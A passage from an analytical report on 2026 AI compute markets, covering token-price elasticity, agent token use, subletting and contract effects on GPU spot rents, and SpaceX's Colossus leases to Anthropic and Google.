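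OpenRouter also estimated the elasticity of demand. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), the estimate fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, through 16 November. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39 percent from the previous four, but spending didn't grow.

The price elasticity of demand for tokens is approaching 1, the level at which price cuts leave spending unchanged. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes it as falling ever closer to zero, but at zero, price cuts would not increase token use.

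The estimate could also have dropped without any change in how customers respond to prices. Suppose token use would grow 60 percent a quarter at constant prices, as better models attract new users, and the true elasticity is always 0.8. The simple calculation then gives an elasticity of 5.3 if prices fall 10 percent in a quarter and 1.6 if they fall 45 percent. Prices fell faster later in the year, so part of the decline in OpenRouter's estimate may come from the method.

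Tunguz's estimates have the same problem, because they attribute all the growth in use to price cuts. He puts the elasticity at 4.3 for Ramp's customers, whose token use grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. He also assumes prices fell 43 percent, but his own figures for use and spending imply a fall of 58 percent and an elasticity of 2.8.

A temporary discount gives a cleaner test, because fewer other things change in a few weeks. OpenAI discounted two models, Luna and Terra, from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily token use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. If Luna's discount was the 80 percent cut that Roytburg describes, spending on Luna nearly tripled, and the price elasticity of demand for it was about 1.6.

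However, the discounted models took most of their added market share from other labs, so total demand responded less than it appears from Luna's figures. 许超 quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as calling demand for computing highly sensitive to price. Switching between sellers weakens that claim too, because customers can move quickly to a cheaper seller without buying much more in total. If total demand were that sensitive, the price cuts of 2026 should have raised spending sharply.

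OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. YipitData, a market research firm, considers them likely to be price-sensitive, and they put more than a quarter of their spending into open models, compared with about 1 percent for Ramp's businesses. OpenRouter's analysis also leaves out subscriptions, free models and direct purchases from labs. According to 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), the analysis also found that large companies tend to keep the savings from lower prices, while fast-growing firms with AI at the centre of their products use more. If so, the elasticity for the whole economy could be lower than OpenRouter's estimate.

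Anthropic's share prospectus provides opposing evidence. The company's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Tunguz notes that quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 percent after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which cost less per task, and infers an elasticity of demand well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model than its predecessor, so the lower cost can't explain all of the increase.

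### Replies to the spending data

Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, expects rents to keep rising and says that token prices at the frontier labs have steadied after the summer's cuts. That may be true of each model's list price, but according to Ramp, the average price customers paid per million tokens fell 21 percent in the month before its November update. The average can fall without any lab changing its prices if customers choose cheaper models or reuse more cached text.

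Others point to AI agents, which use far more tokens per task than people do. On OpenRouter, agents sent 79 percent of all tokens in November, up from 19 percent the previous December. The average agent request in October had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 in the average request from a person.

Agents increase spending much less than they increase token use. An agent sends the same instructions and files back to the model at every step, so the provider can cache most of the input. In early November, agent requests cost about $0.12 per million tokens, while requests from people cost $0.41. The average agent request used 25 times as many tokens as a person's but cost only 7 times as much, about 1 cent compared with 0.14 cents. It probably also used closer to 7 times as much chip time than 25 times.

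Agents at ordinary businesses also don't seem to work around the clock yet. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3 percent. People may still start most agents' tasks during working hours, which would limit how many tasks the agents do. But demand that peaks on weekdays requires more chips than the same demand spread evenly.

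The best reply is that none of these datasets include the labs' own use of chips. Customers' token bills don't cover training or the work of the labs' own agents. If a lab's internal use doubles from 15 percent of its computing power, Anthropic's level in September, its total demand for chips rises 15 percent even if sales don't grow. The lab has to pay for the extra chips from its profits or with investors' money.

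### Whether cheaper tokens caused any of the falls

Token prices fell by more than 90 percent between 2023 and mid-2026, a period that includes all of the first fall in rents. But demand for chips must have grown several-fold in 2023, so cheaper tokens can't have reduced it that year. Lower rents probably also caused some of the fall in token prices, since they made tokens cheaper to produce.

Cheaper tokens were at most a small and temporary cause of the second fall, because token prices kept falling all summer while B200 rents returned to their May level by late August. The explanation fits the start of this fall better, since Silicon Data's token index peaked in late May, within days of the H100's and B200's rental peaks. Businesses were also starting to control their AI costs, which could have weakened demand for chips in June. Amazon and Meta, for example, scrapped internal leaderboards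 that ranked employees by token use in May, according to Roytburg.

The timing is also plausible for the third fall. Business spending stalled in August, and since early October spending on OpenRouter has lagged behind token use. A lab with weak sales could take two months to start renting fewer extra chips. Kharazian suspects that businesses spent less on rented GPUs in November, but he thinks the Thanksgiving holiday may explain it. Lower rents would also have reduced their bills.

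This explanation fits the pattern across chips less well. Cheaper tokens should lower the rents of all chips used to serve models, but the B300's rent fell weeks before the B200's, and the H100's hardly changed. B200 rents also kept rising until early November, although Ramp's figures had been nearly flat since August. The extra supply that The Information describes explains the differences between chips more easily.

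Flat spending would become a bigger problem for rents if it lasted. When rents are 48 percent higher, the same revenue buys 32 percent fewer GPU-hours. Long contracts delay the effect, but Tunguz reports that CoreWeave charges 30 to 50 percent more when customers renew. Labs that can't pass the increase on to their own customers would need much more output from each chip or more money from investors.

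Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, expects this problem to persist. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but Dubach finds that prices have fallen almost as fast as usage has grown, so cheaper tokens alone don't increase revenue. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds that fund neocloud data centres vulnerable if token prices don't hold up.

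If investors stopped covering the gap while customers' spending was still flat, the labs would have to match their use of chips to their sales, and rents could fall sharply. Rents on all the chips they use would probably fall together, and long-term rates would fall too, because no one would expect a quick recovery. Neither had happened by early December.

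## Large tenants, short leases and resold capacity

Rents can fall even when customers want as much computing as before. Most AI chips are under contract, so the spot price also depends on who holds the contracts and whether they need every chip they reserved. Resold reservations helped lower H100 rents in 2024. In November 2026, SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters by 20 to 35 percent, and brokers described AI startups subletting servers they didn't need.

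### How contracts move the spot price

In the invented market, 10,000 chips rent for $3 an hour each. If a lab sublets 2,000 of the chips it holds on contract, the price drops to $2. The lab may have moved some of its work to its own data centre and be doing as much computing as before.

If the lab's contract ended instead, the owner would have the same 2,000 chips to rent out, but it might hold out for another long-term tenant. A subletter has less reason to wait, because it owes the rent whether or not it sublets the chips. A tenant that owes $4 an hour per chip on a take-or-pay contract loses $4 an hour on an idle chip and $2 an hour on one it sublets for $2, so even an offer of 50 cents an hour would reduce its loss.

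Customers can also move from hourly rental to long contracts. GPU Markets called this absorption when it tried to explain the dip in listed B200 prices in April. The effect on the spot price depends on which chips the contracts cover. The table assumes that customers for 2,000 chips sign long contracts and would otherwise have paid any likely hourly price.

| Who signs, and for which chips | Chips left for hourly rental | Spot price |
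|---|---|---|
| Hourly renters, for the chips they already use | 8,000 | $3 |
| Hourly renters, for newly installed chips | 10,000 | $2 |
| New customers, for chips that had rented by the hour | 8,000 | $4 |

Absorption therefore lowers the spot price only in the second case, where the new chips are as much a cause as the contracts. In the first case, the price stays the same but may become less stable. If a fifth of hourly renters leave, along with the chips they rent, a later drop in demand of 2,000 chips lowers the price by $1.25 instead of $1.

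### The resales of 2024

The reservations that flooded the market in 2024 were made during the 2023 shortage. According to Cheah, older providers had seen GPU rents collapse after cryptocurrency booms, so they pushed customers to commit for three to five years and usually to pay 50 to 100 percent in advance. Many startups, especially in image generation, accepted these terms to be first in line for a new cluster.

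Some tenants soon had more chips than their customers needed. The Information reports that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had so few paying users that it discussed subleasing servers it rented from Amazon.

There were also fewer companies training their own models. Cheah counted more than 50 large H100 clusters, while fewer than 50 teams might still want one.

Most of the underused clusters had 8 to 64 servers, or 64 to 512 chips. Some holders offered a fixed rate, but auctions and open listings pushed prices down more.

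Cheah doesn't say how many chips came back this way. If 50 clusters of 512 chips had all been offered for hourly rental, they would have added 25,600 H100s, less than 3 percent of those NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2023. But if a tenth of all H100s were already rented by the hour, the added chips would have increased the hourly supply by 28 percent and, at an elasticity of 1, lowered the price by 22 percent. Resales on that scale could explain a good part of one year's fall, but not the whole drop from $4.70 to less than $2.

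Resales also made small blocks much cheaper than large ones. Two startups with 64 spare servers each, in different buildings, can't offer a customer one cluster of 128. That helps explain why Cheah expected large clusters to hold their price. One provider, Voltage Park, was already charging more for H100s with the fast networking that large training runs need.

### CoreWeave's terms in spring 2026

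By spring 2026, providers again had more bargaining power than their customers. Tunguz reported that CoreWeave had raised prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, which together multiplied the smallest possible commitment by 3.6. At a hypothetical starting rate of $4 per chip per hour, a startup renting 64 chips would have seen its minimum commitment rise from $2.2 million to $8.1 million.

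A startup that needed chips for only a year could rent by the hour, look for another provider, or sign for three years anyway. Renting by the hour raises the spot price directly, and signing for three years can raise it too, by keeping chips out of the hourly market for longer. CoreWeave's new terms may therefore have added to the spring surge in B200 rents, but CoreWeave could impose them only because chips were already scarce.

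Long contracts later push prices back down, when tenants resell capacity they don't need. A startup that signs for three years but needs the chips for only one has two years of capacity to sublet. In the first cycle, tenants who had reserved capacity in 2023 resold it cheaply in 2024. Three-year contracts signed in spring 2026 run until 2029, well into the life of NVIDIA's next chips, so tenants could be reselling capacity for years.

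### SpaceX becomes a landlord

SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes Elon Musk's AI business, rents out chips on much shorter terms. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*, the data centre has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips.

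Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's share prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The deal also covered some capacity at a second site, Colossus 2.

The headline figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) covers the full three years. But according to an amended prospectus quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, the contract allowed notice of termination after the first three months. Including the notice period, Anthropic had committed to about six months, or at most $7.5 billion. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce.

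There are several accounts of why SpaceX had chips to spare:

- SpaceX told investors that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports.
- Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX couldn't make the site work for its own models. It had trouble linking Colossus 1 to campuses more than 10 miles away, the network was ageing, and the chips came from different generations.
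- The Information preferred a simpler explanation, that too few people were using Grok, SpaceX's AI model.

The critic Ed Zitron, quoted by Arpu, sees such deals as a sign that AI companies have overbuilt. SpaceX may have, but it doesn't follow that the whole market had too many chips. The lease moved chips from a company with little use for them to Anthropic, which was short of capacity and wanted it mainly to serve Claude subscribers. The B200's rental price also set a record that same month.

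The lease may even have contributed to the second fall. Anthropic's new capacity arrived in May and June, just as rents for the H200, H100 and B200 began to fall. If Anthropic had been renting chips at short notice that spring, it could have stopped once Colossus 1 was available, reducing hourly demand even as its total use rose. On the assumptions behind the estimate for the June order, the B200's 31 percent fall would have required demand to drop by about 70,000 chips, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic had been renting close to that many by the hour.

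SpaceX signed a second large tenant, Google, in June. Google pays $920 million a month under an agreement running until June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). The full fee began in October. If SpaceX missed a September delivery date, Google could leave or take fewer chips at a lower fee. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, infers that SpaceX still had to install much of this capacity when it signed. Parekh reports that Google's lease also has a 90-day exit.

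### How Anthropic's lease changed

By October, Anthropic's lease was bigger and harder to leave quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the two companies' filings.

| Filing | Monthly payment | Earliest notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October 2026, first agreement | About $3.1 billion for both agreements at full delivery | January 2027 | Early April 2027 |
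| Anthropic, October 2026, second agreement | Included above | March 2027 | End of May 2027 |

SpaceX had come to depend on Anthropic for much of its revenue. An unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) puts Anthropic's share at nearly a third in the third quarter.

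Anthropic has good reason to keep some leases short. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while it owes billions for computing power. But short-term capacity costs more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its short-term computing at $5.0 billion in a single quarter. Its longer commitments come to $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, not counting some leases that haven't started. As that capacity arrives, Anthropic could drop the expensive short leases and still use more chips in total.

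Its departure could lower rents a lot. At about $11 per GPU-hour, $3.1 billion a month pays for roughly 390,000 Blackwell chips, which have the computing power of almost a million H100s. That is about four fifths of the capacity that the remote-access rule might free. SpaceX would probably look for other large tenants first, and the two agreements end at different times, so the chips wouldn't all reach the hourly market at once.

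The replacement capacity may also be late. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements either depend on its suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the SpaceX leases can end before the capacity meant to replace them exists. If SpaceX took its chips back before then, Anthropic would have to find others quickly, and spot rents would rise.

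### The price cut and the returned H200s

On 24 November 2026, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering those H200s to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

SpaceX资讯 reports that the new small-cluster rate was about the same as what Anthropic and Google were paying. At the midpoint of each range, small renters had been paying $15.25 and large ones about $11, a 39 percent premium. That premium disappeared, while the large tenants' prices did not change.

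When chips are scarce, small renters pay more than large renters because they can't reserve a whole data centre months ahead and have to take what is left. During the 2024 surplus they paid less, which suggests that small blocks of chips had become easier to find.

This evidence is less informative about large clusters. Anthropic and Google signed their agreements earlier, so their rents would have stayed the same for a while even if demand for large clusters had weakened. The price of a new lease for 10,000 or more chips would be a better guide, but nobody publishes that price.

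According to 凤凰网, Musk says rents for large, complete clusters suited to training are rising, sometimes by a lot, while rents for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs are falling. He adds that SpaceX's average rent per GPU is still rising.

Parekh quotes a gloomier account from SemiAnalysis: "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown". Both accounts could be right about SpaceX. If 95 percent of its chips went to large tenants whose rent rose from $11.00 to $11.50, and the other 5 percent to small tenants whose rent fell from $15.25 to $11.00, the average rent would still rise 2 percent. The main disagreement is over whether the weakness will spread to large clusters. Musk has an interest in saying that it won't, since SpaceX is publicly traded and gets much of its revenue from renting out chips.

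SpaceX may have cut its prices to follow the market, rather than being the first warning sign, as Parekh calls it. Ornn's B300 price had already fallen to $10.87 by 23 November, which is within SpaceX's new range. If SpaceX's small clusters contain B300s, the company had probably been asking more than the market rate and had to match it. Knowing the exact date of the cut, and whether Ornn's index includes SpaceX's own rentals, would help to settle this.

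SpaceX also had reasons to rent out its chips quickly. Most of its leases are short, and it plans to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, compared with 2.5 to 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the cut to slow that expansion. It assumes a rent of about $12 an hour for the newest Blackwell systems in its model and still expects new Blackwell projects to earn a good return.

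The H200 offer of $5 was 23 percent below Ornn's price of $6.53 at the time, but a tenant for 50,000 chips would normally get a lower rate than someone who rents a few by the hour. The $5 price was still more than the $4.56 that an H200 cost in early September. The chips won't be available until 2027, so they can't have added to the supply in November, though some customers may have put off renting because they knew a cheaper offer was coming.

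The returned H200s are a small part of what Anthropic rents. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 of them cost about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of Anthropic's full payment to SpaceX. Musk says Anthropic told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted much more capacity, which it could do while still giving up its oldest chips. But 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreement would end by mid-2027, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's account unless the companies sign a new agreement.

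Smaller neoclouds have the most to lose if the premium doesn't return. SpaceX资讯 notes that many of them lack long contracts with large customers, depend on high spot rents and old chips, and borrow against their GPUs. Lower rents reduce what they can borrow. CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to record lows by late November, and the financing arm of server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it wouldn't lend to AI cloud startups with heavy capital needs.

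### What brokers report

On 3 December, The Information reported that brokers had heard of AI startups quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need. In *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, McKay (2026) reports that, according to one broker, a well-known startup had begun reselling capacity even though its main AI business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month.

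A startup that resells reserved capacity may have reserved enough for its busiest month, as companies do when they expect chips to be impossible to find later, so reselling doesn't necessarily mean it is in trouble. Holding a reserve makes less sense once chips are easy to rent at short notice. A small drop in scarcity can therefore lead companies to resell capacity they had been hoarding, which makes chips even easier to find.

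The unsold servers that The Information had described three days earlier differ from sublet ones because they add nothing to the rental supply until somebody installs them. Their owners may eventually rent them out instead of selling them, and cheaper servers also lower the rent that new owners need to break even. McKay reports that some companies were rushing to sell their GPUs and that prices for multi-year rentals had fallen considerably.

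Faisal, citing The Information, puts that fall at 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks for some long leases. It can't have been typical of the market. Silicon Data's 24-month rate for a B200 was $5.99 in early December, so a 35 percent fall would mean a recent rate of about $9.20, far above even the $7.21 in its index for on-demand rental. The cuts were more likely on leases priced at the height of the shortage.

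Other companies were still short of chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it to their customers. They were finding it harder to lease enough, and some had started buying chips. McKay suggests that the problem may be how the chips are allocated. A startup with a two-month gap between training runs can't easily supply a company that needs the same chips every day for two years.

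The brokers' accounts are anonymous and give no numbers. Brokers also hear from people who want to sell, and a company that uses all its chips has no reason to call a broker. These reports are good evidence that subletting was happening in late 2026, but they don't show that there was enough of it to explain the fall in rents.

### Telling idle chips from reassigned ones

Figures on how many chips are in use could settle why rental prices fall, but only if they also show who is using the chips. For example, a lab might rent 10,000 chips on a take-or-pay contract and then need only 6,000.

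| Situation | Chips the lab pays for | Chips the lab uses | Chips subtenants use | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The lab needs fewer chips | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| The lab sublets the rest | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The provider's revenue is the same in all three rows, so a company like CoreWeave could report fully rented data centres while two fifths of one tenant's chips sat idle. Electricity use would reveal the idle chips, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. It wouldn't distinguish the first row from the third, because that requires knowing whose work the chips are doing.

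The share of listed chips in use would also be misleading, because it falls when supply grows and customers keep renting the same number of chips. If customers are renting 9,000 of 10,000 listed chips and the lab lists its 4,000 idle ones, the share drops from 90 to 64 percent.

Even complete records for one lab wouldn't show where its subtenants came from. If they had previously rented 4,000 chips elsewhere, those chips may now be idle, in which case total use hasn't changed since the lab cut back. If they are new customers, total use has grown by 4,000 chips. An analyst would need weekly counts from many providers, for each chip generation, of the chips installed, the chips doing work, and the chips that tenants had sublet.

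The 50,000 H200s will provide a small test in 2027 of whether demand has fallen. If a new tenant rents them and Anthropic's total use of chips keeps growing, the capacity has only moved to another tenant. Demand has fallen if the chips sit idle while Anthropic's total use shrinks.
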